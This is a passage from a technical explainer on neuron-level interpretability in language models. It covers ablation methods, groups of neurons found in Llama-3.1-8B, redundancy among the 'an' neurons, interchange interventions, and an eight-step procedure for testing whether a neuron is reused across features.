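Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is the slope of its response to the signal. A negative γ means the unit is a counterweight. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, 52 of which were counterweights. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. A unit that switches on only after a large loss would have produced a flat line followed by a rise.

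A straight line doesn't rule out dormant backups, though. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is neutral. Such a unit fits Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight, but it is also a backup that ordinary tests would miss. Their study also covers only one task and units chosen because their output directions were clearly related to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among neurons in general could be quite different.

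Their way of varying the signal also shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron activates at 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 moves it four times as far below the midpoint as a false statement does. Later layers then receive an exaggerated "false" signal on both kinds of statement. Zero ablation is safer for a neuron that is normally close to 0 when it isn't needed.

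Layers often oppose each other even without an ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. They measured whole layers, so we don't know which neurons do the correcting. But removing a neuron may well also reduce the next layer's opposition to it, which would make the neuron look less important than its output suggests.

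### Finding groups of neurons that matter together

If ablating neurons one at a time can miss redundant ones, we can look for groups of neurons instead. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing any tasks in advance.

They first scored the model's neurons on ten million prompts, at the last token of each. If h is a neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the model's top prediction, the neuron's score is

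|h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

The score multiplies a neuron's activation by how quickly the prediction changes with that activation. On each prompt, the method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. A neuron only has to score well within its own layer, so partly redundant neurons with small effects can still qualify. The method would miss perfectly redundant neurons, as in the OR gate, because their gradients are zero.

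Shilov and colleagues next connected neurons that often appeared among the top five on the same prompts. Neurons that often make the top five will often appear together by chance, so they used a z-score, which compares the actual number of joint appearances with the number expected from each neuron's own frequency. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were independent, we would expect 1,000 joint appearances, with a standard deviation of about 31. The required z-score of at least 8 would then mean about 1,250 joint appearances. They also required at least five joint appearances, which matters for neurons that very rarely make the top five.

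They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide this network of connections into groups they call communities. They ran it at six resolutions, a setting that controls group size, then pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They treated 17 neurons separately as "always on" because these were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

#### Three tests of a group

Shilov and colleagues tested a group by intervening at the last token of new prompts. Let C be the group's neurons in a set of layers S, and let p be the model's next-token distribution without the intervention.

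| Test | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | KL(p ‖ p without C) | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | KL(p ‖ p with only C and the always-on neurons in S) | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | KL(p ‖ p with only the always-on neurons in S) | At least 0.7 |

All three tests leave the attention heads and the MLP neurons in other layers in place. Without the layer necessity test, any group in a layer that doesn't affect the prediction could pass as sufficient.

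A group can pass the thresholds even if the model's output changes somewhat. For instance, a group that changed two words' probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each would count as sufficient, although the model would no longer give the right word a higher probability.

Redundancy can also make a useful group fail the necessity test. If two groups can each do the same job, removing either one changes little. The method works best when the substitutes are in the same group.

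#### How much of the model's behaviour do the groups explain?

On 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. A single group passed across at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts, and across at least twelve on 3.3%. These groups only partly explain the prediction, since the rest of the model still contributes to it.

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which kept the groups' sizes and layers the same. In a smaller run, the real groups explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled groups explained 2.91%. The grouping clearly matters, but shuffled groups can pass the test too, perhaps because some contain a single neuron that accounts for most of a layer's effect.

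A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function. Of these, 42.3% helped complete common phrases, and 19.5% suppressed particular words that the model would otherwise predict too often. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of these labels may be wrong or too broad.

### Six neurons and the word after "an"

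The six neurons that make a vowel-initial word follow "an" illustrate redundancy within a group. Removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99.

Oddly, removing every neuron in their six layers except four always-on ones did less damage, with a median of 3.15. Some of the other neurons may normally oppose the six, so removing only the six would leave that opposition unbalanced. Shilov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

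They did test how the six neurons work together. On 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests, they removed everything in the six layers except the group and the always-on neurons, then tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the group's members. Each of the six is in a different layer, so we can name it by its layer.

| Group members removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
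| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

To calculate the interaction between the neurons in layers 5 and 14, we first subtract the 0.06 that remains when the whole group is present. Removing either neuron adds at most 0.01, while removing both adds 0.59. The interaction is therefore between 0.57 and 0.59, so nearly all the damage appears only when both are missing.

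The neuron in layer 12 follows the same pattern. Removing it alone adds at most 0.01, but removing it after the other two adds 1.55. Part of this increase comes from an interaction among all three neurons. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 adds 0.59, more than removing any other pair, so the three possible pairs together add at most 3 × 0.59 = 1.77. Removing all three neurons adds 2.14, which leaves at least 0.37 that the pairs can't account for.

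Removing all six neurons gives a KL divergence of 4.56, and restoring only the neuron in layer 14 lowers it to 0.68. This neuron alone can recover most of the group's effect, even though removing it while the other five remain makes almost no difference. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can make up for its absence, since keeping only those two of the six gives a KL divergence of about 0.2.

#### A large interaction doesn't require compensation

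Shilov and colleagues describe the group as a form of redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally but can partly substitute for one another. They can do so without any neuron responding to the loss of another. Suppose three neurons each add 3 to the gap between the logits of two words.

| Neurons left | Logit gap | Probability of the right word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99.99% | 0 |
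| 2 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Each neuron always contributes exactly 3 to the logit gap, so the neurons don't interact in the logits. They do interact strongly in the KL divergence, because removing the first few only reduces a gap that was wider than necessary. To distinguish this from self-repair, we would also need to measure the logits for each subset. If later layers compensate, the gap will shrink by less than the removed neuron's own contribution.

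#### One neuron that the copying group can't replace

Other groups have less redundancy. One group of seven neurons, spread over four layers, helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. For example, after a passage that mentions the file "Delta.exe", the group helps the model predict "Delta" again. Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A single ablation is enough to find the copying neuron, but not any of the six "an" neurons. We can't infer reuse across functions from either result. The copying neuron could be essential for copying and have no other function, while one of the "an" neurons that looks unimportant could contribute to several other functions.

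### Why the groups can't show which neurons are reused

Shilov and colleagues call their groups reusable because the same group matters on many prompts. The "an" group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an". This is good evidence that the model uses the group repeatedly for one function, but it doesn't show that any member also serves another function.

The Leiden algorithm couldn't have found such a neuron directly, because at each resolution it puts every neuron in only one group. Suppose neuron 1 works with neuron 2 on grammar and with neuron 3 on arithmetic. The algorithm can group neuron 1 with neuron 2, with neuron 3, or with both. Each of the first two groupings hides one of neuron 1's functions. The third keeps both functions in one group but doesn't show that only neuron 1 takes part in both.

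Pooling the six resolutions lets a neuron appear in several groups, but those groups may be larger and smaller versions of the same one, so we can't use the number of groups as a participation count. Shilov and colleagues also removed the always-on neurons from the groups, even though those neurons affect the widest range of prompts and may include some of the most heavily reused.

The specificity of the "an" group doesn't rule out reuse either, because the tests apply to the whole group. The neuron in layer 14 might also help with some other function, alongside different neurons. If so, removing the "an" group would remove only one of the neurons that serve that function, and the others could compensate.

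## Which tests would show that a neuron is reused?

The most direct test of reuse is an interchange intervention, which copies a neuron's activation from text about one feature into text about another. If the neuron contributes the same thing to both features, we should be able to predict how the output will change. The test can mislead us if we chose the features badly or if other neurons can do the same job, so it works best as part of a longer procedure.

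1. Define the features by labelled text and not by a decomposition. For "Monday" and "Tuesday", we could collect prompts that should end in each word, along with similar prompts that should end in neither. We also write down what we think the neuron contributes, such as "the next word is a day". If its activation is no different on the labelled prompts, its place in the two features probably came from the decomposition.

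2. Compare the overlap between A and B with chance. An overlap near chance counts against reuse, but only weakly, because two features could have a single neuron in common and still reuse it.

3. Repeat the decomposition with new seeds, other dictionary sizes and another method. If the neuron drops out of one feature in most runs, its participation is weak evidence about the model.

4. Remove the shared neurons, the neurons that only A uses and the neurons that only B uses, each set separately. Compare each result with the removal of random neurons that have similar activations. If removing the shared neurons harms only one feature, or harms both no more than the random neurons do, that counts against reuse.

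5. Remove the neuron together with possible substitutes, since redundancy can hide its effect in step 4. If adding the neuron to a set never increases the damage, we have no evidence that the model needs it.

6. Add a little of the neuron's write vector to the stream on text about each feature, and check whether the right answer gains or loses. If it loses in one feature, the neuron's output is probably an error there that other neurons cancel.

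7. Swap the neuron's activation between the features and compare the change with the prediction. A different change counts against reuse, even if it is large.

8. Predict what the neuron will do in a third feature that played no part in the earlier steps. If the prediction fails, our description of the neuron was wrong or too broad.

### Removing shared and unshared neurons separately

Random controls matter because removing almost any large set of units does some damage. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), setting the top 1% of units for a grammatical pattern to their average activations lowered performance by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, about three-quarters as much.

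Li and Subramani carried out the three-way split in step 4, but only on attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For each pair of tasks, they removed the components in both circuits, then those in only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components in only one task's circuit usually harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was again the exception, since removing the components only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. They couldn't repeat this test with neurons because the circuits shared almost no neurons.

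Researchers could run a version of the test on the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. All 16 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for the months task are among the 28 they found for addition, which leaves 12 for addition alone and none for months alone. Removing the 12 should harm addition much more than the months task. If it harmed both equally, the two lists of neurons would be a poor guide to which neurons each task needs.

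### What should replace the removed activation?

Every ablation replaces the neuron's activation with some chosen value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for attention heads, that zero ablation removes both the mean output and the variation around it. Mean ablation removes only the variation. Zero can also be an unnatural value for the neuron, whereas the mean is, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues, the best single guess when the real value is unknown.

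Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. This value occurs naturally, but it may give later layers false information about the current text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers replacing the activation with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible.

When an ablation replaces a neuron's activation with values taken from other text, the choice of text can matter more than the type of ablation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on text about Monday and Tuesday and 0 on everything else. Its average over the Monday and Tuesday prompts is 4, so replacing its activation on those prompts with that average (mean ablation) would change nothing, and the neuron would look irrelevant. Resampling activations from the same prompts would fail for the same reason. The replacement values should therefore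 come from similar text that involves neither feature.

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares the damage each method causes across grammatical patterns. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero. It was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often aren't close to zero. The weekday neurons of Shafran and colleagues come from GPT-2 Large, so anyone who ablates them should try both methods.

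### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a source and a base. We run the model on the source and record the neuron's activation. We then run the model on the base, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one, and let the later layers respond. If the activations are a(source) and a(base), the swap adds

(a(source) − a(base)) **v**

to the residual stream, where **v** is the neuron's write vector. If **v** is (0, 2) and the activation rises from 1 to 3, the swap adds (0, 4).

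Researchers use causal abstraction to judge whether the resulting output is right. This theory compares the network with a simpler causal model, a small algorithm whose variables have known meanings. For example, the algorithm might classify a noun as singular or plural and then output "is" or "are". We make the same swap in the algorithm by giving its singular-or-plural variable the value from the source, then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

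*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an exact match between a network and an algorithm as agreement for every input and every intervention. Researchers can test only some of these combinations, so they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested combinations on which the two agree. *PLOT* (2026) describes the same measure for several kinds of site in a network, including subsets of neurons.

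This accuracy can be misleadingly high. If the algorithm predicts no change on 70 of 100 pairs, a neuron with no effect on the output scores 70%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore focuses on pairs where the swap should change the output. Swaps that should change nothing are still useful as a separate control.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies the method to single neurons. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from one prompt of the form "The year after Y is" (the source) into another (the base) should make the model answer with the year after the source's Y. To test reuse, the source and base prompts have to involve different features.

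Suppose we think a neuron represents that a noun is plural, and that the model uses it to predict both verbs and pronouns. We copy the neuron's activation from "The keys", where the verb should be "are", into "I dropped the key and picked", where the pronoun should be "it". If the neuron is reused, "them" should become more likely relative to "it". Copying the activation from "I dropped the keys and picked" into "The key" should likewise make "are" more likely relative to "is".

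We should measure changes in logits as well as in the top answer, because swapping one neuron's activation will rarely change the answer. If the neuron has substitutes, we may have to swap their activations too before the output changes. If the output changes as predicted, we still need to check whether the same later neurons respond in both features.

We learn less from an interchange on one neuron than from one on a group, because it replaces only one number. If "plural" gives the neuron an activation of 4 in both kinds of prompt, copying 4 into a pronoun prompt from a verb prompt is the same as copying it from another pronoun prompt. The swap between features tests whether the same activation has the same meaning in both. In the earlier networks A and B, neuron 1 had an activation of 1 on both features, so swapping it would have changed nothing in either network. We need inputs on which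 the activation varies within each feature, and a prediction about what that variation means.

### Swaps can create unnatural combinations

An activation copied from another input is a value the neuron does take, but it may never occur together with the other neurons' current values. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each sometimes reach 5, but never on the same input. Copying 5 into neuron 1 while neuron 2 is at 5 puts the layer in a state that no input produces.

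Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that it is hard to swap neurons' values between natural activations without producing unnatural ones. If two neurons' natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around their average, then (1, 0) and (0, 1), measured from that average, are both natural. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. With enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which the neurons' values can combine freely.

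An unnatural state does no harm if its difference from natural states doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call the difference pernicious when it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as predicted, but for the wrong reason. A pernicious difference would undermine the claim that the model uses a neuron for pronouns on ordinary text, but not the weaker claim that the neuron can affect pronouns.

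Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to interventions. They scored several checks by the probability that a misleading success would look more suspicious than a genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is chance level. Two common checks, which measure how far the altered activity is from natural activity, never scored above 0.62 and often scored below 0.5, so a swap can be misleading even if it leaves the activity looking normal.

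Their own check limits each neuron in later layers to the range it has on natural prompts with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. The second case is more worrying for single-neuron swaps, which also combine ordinary values in unusual ways.

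Such failures may be uncommon. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the proportion was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but that intervention searched for a suitable direction after the researchers had excluded the model's main signal. Copying one neuron's activation involves no such search, so it should be less likely to activate a hidden pathway. We can lower the risk further by keeping the source and base prompts as similar as the two features allow.

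### What each explanation predicts

In each row of the table, only one explanation applies, except in the redundancy row, where the model also reuses the neuron. "Adds up" means that removing several neurons together does about as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

| Explanation | Overlap across runs | Remove the shared neuron | Remove A-only or B-only neurons | Remove possible substitutes too | Swap activations between A and B | Try a new feature |
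|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Above chance and stable | A and B get worse | Only the matching feature gets worse | Damage adds up | Predicted change in both | Predicted effect |
| Packing | Near chance, but can be stable | A and B get worse | Only the matching feature gets worse | Damage adds up | Wrong change in A or B | No predicted effect |
| Redundancy | Above chance and stable | Little change | Little change if these also have substitutes | Much more damage than the sum | Little change until we swap the substitutes too | Effect may stay hidden |
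| Mixing | Varies with the seed or method | Often only A or only B gets worse | No consistent pattern | Damage adds up | Often no effect in A or B | No predicted effect |
| Always-on neuron | High with nearly every feature | A, B and unrelated text get worse | Only the matching feature gets worse | Damage adds up | Little change if its activation hardly varies | Affects unrelated features too |
| One broader feature | High, and some runs merge A and B | A and B get worse | Little effect on either | Damage adds up | Predicted change in both | Effect only within the broader feature |

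Removal gives the same results for reuse and packing in all three columns. Only the swap and the new feature clearly distinguish the two, while the overlap can at most suggest an answer. Neither the swap nor the overlap distinguishes reuse from one broader feature, so we need the neurons that belong to only A or only B to tell those apart.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. We suspect that a neuron represents "plural" for both verbs and pronouns, and the early tests support this.

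The layer has 10,000 neurons. The verb and pronoun features contain 100 each and share nine, where we would expect one by chance. Our neuron is in both features in nine of ten runs. On prompts about "the keys", its activation is 4 in both features. Removing it lowers the probability of "are" from 80% to 35%, with the remaining probability on "is", and lowers the probability of "them" from 80% to 35%. The KL divergence is 0.42 in both cases, compared with about 0.01 when we remove similar random neurons. Removing other shared neurons with it does no more damage than we would expect from their separate effects. Adding its write vector makes the right answer more likely in both features.

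So far, we have tested only prompts about plural nouns, so although the evidence of reuse looks strong, we now add prompts about singular nouns and swap activations.

| Source | Base | Activation before and after | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys" | "The key" | 0 → 4 | "Are" gains on "is" | "Are" gains 2 logits on "is" |
| "The keys" | "I dropped the key and picked" | 4 → 4 | "Them" gains on "it" | No change |
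| "The key" | "I dropped the keys and picked" | 4 → 0 | "It" gains on "them" | "Them" falls to 35%, "up" rises to 65%, and "it" doesn't gain on "them" |

The neuron's activation differs between singular and plural nouns in verb prompts, but is 4 for both in pronoun prompts. In pronoun prompts, its output makes pronouns more likely than words such as "up", without favouring "them" over "it". Removing the neuron made the plural pronoun less likely only because it would have made any pronoun less likely.

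The neuron's write vector raises "are" relative to "is", and it also raises both "them" and "it" relative to other words. This fits packing better than reuse, because each effect is useful in one feature and has almost no influence in the other, where the words it affects are unlikely anyway.

We also test a third feature, the choice between "this" and "these". If the neuron represented "plural" in general, raising its activation should make "these" more likely, but doing so has no effect on the choice. The neuron could still have some other function that verbs and pronouns share, but that hypothesis would need to be tested on new prompts.

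### What published studies have tested

Feucht and colleagues come closest to the full procedure, since they removed the addition neurons and also copied sums between tasks. But each copy combined the output of many neurons, and they usually removed the 28 addition neurons as a group.

Shilov and colleagues provide some of the evidence needed for step 3. They ranked the neurons in layer 18 by activation and gradient, without using the learned directions. Their top 40 for weekday questions included 14 of the 15 neurons on Feucht and colleagues' weekday list, and their top 40 for addition included 17 of the 28 on the addition list. If the top 40 were chosen at random, the expected overlaps would be about 0.04 and 0.08 neurons. The weekday list therefore doesn't depend much on the method, but the addition list is less certain.

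Other studies cover parts of the procedure. Shafran and colleagues did a version of step 2 and amplified the shared weekday neurons, but their main experiments didn't remove those neurons or swap their activations. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six "an" neurons, but only for one function. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses interchange on single neurons to test explanations of what they represent, not to compare two features. No published study seems to have taken one neuron through all eight steps.

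The two addition neurons with period 2 would be good candidates. One fires when an even and an odd number add up to an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers add up to an even one. They push the stream in opposite directions. We could copy both activations from "6+9=" into "six months after August", where the sum is 14. If the model reuses these neurons for months, January (13) and March (15) should become more likely relative to February (14). Copying from "6+10=" should change little, because that sum is also even. We could then copy each neuron's activation separately, and repeat the test in the other direction, from months into addition. If copying worked within addition but not between addition and months, the group of 28 might still serve both tasks, but we would have no good evidence that the model reuses these two neurons.
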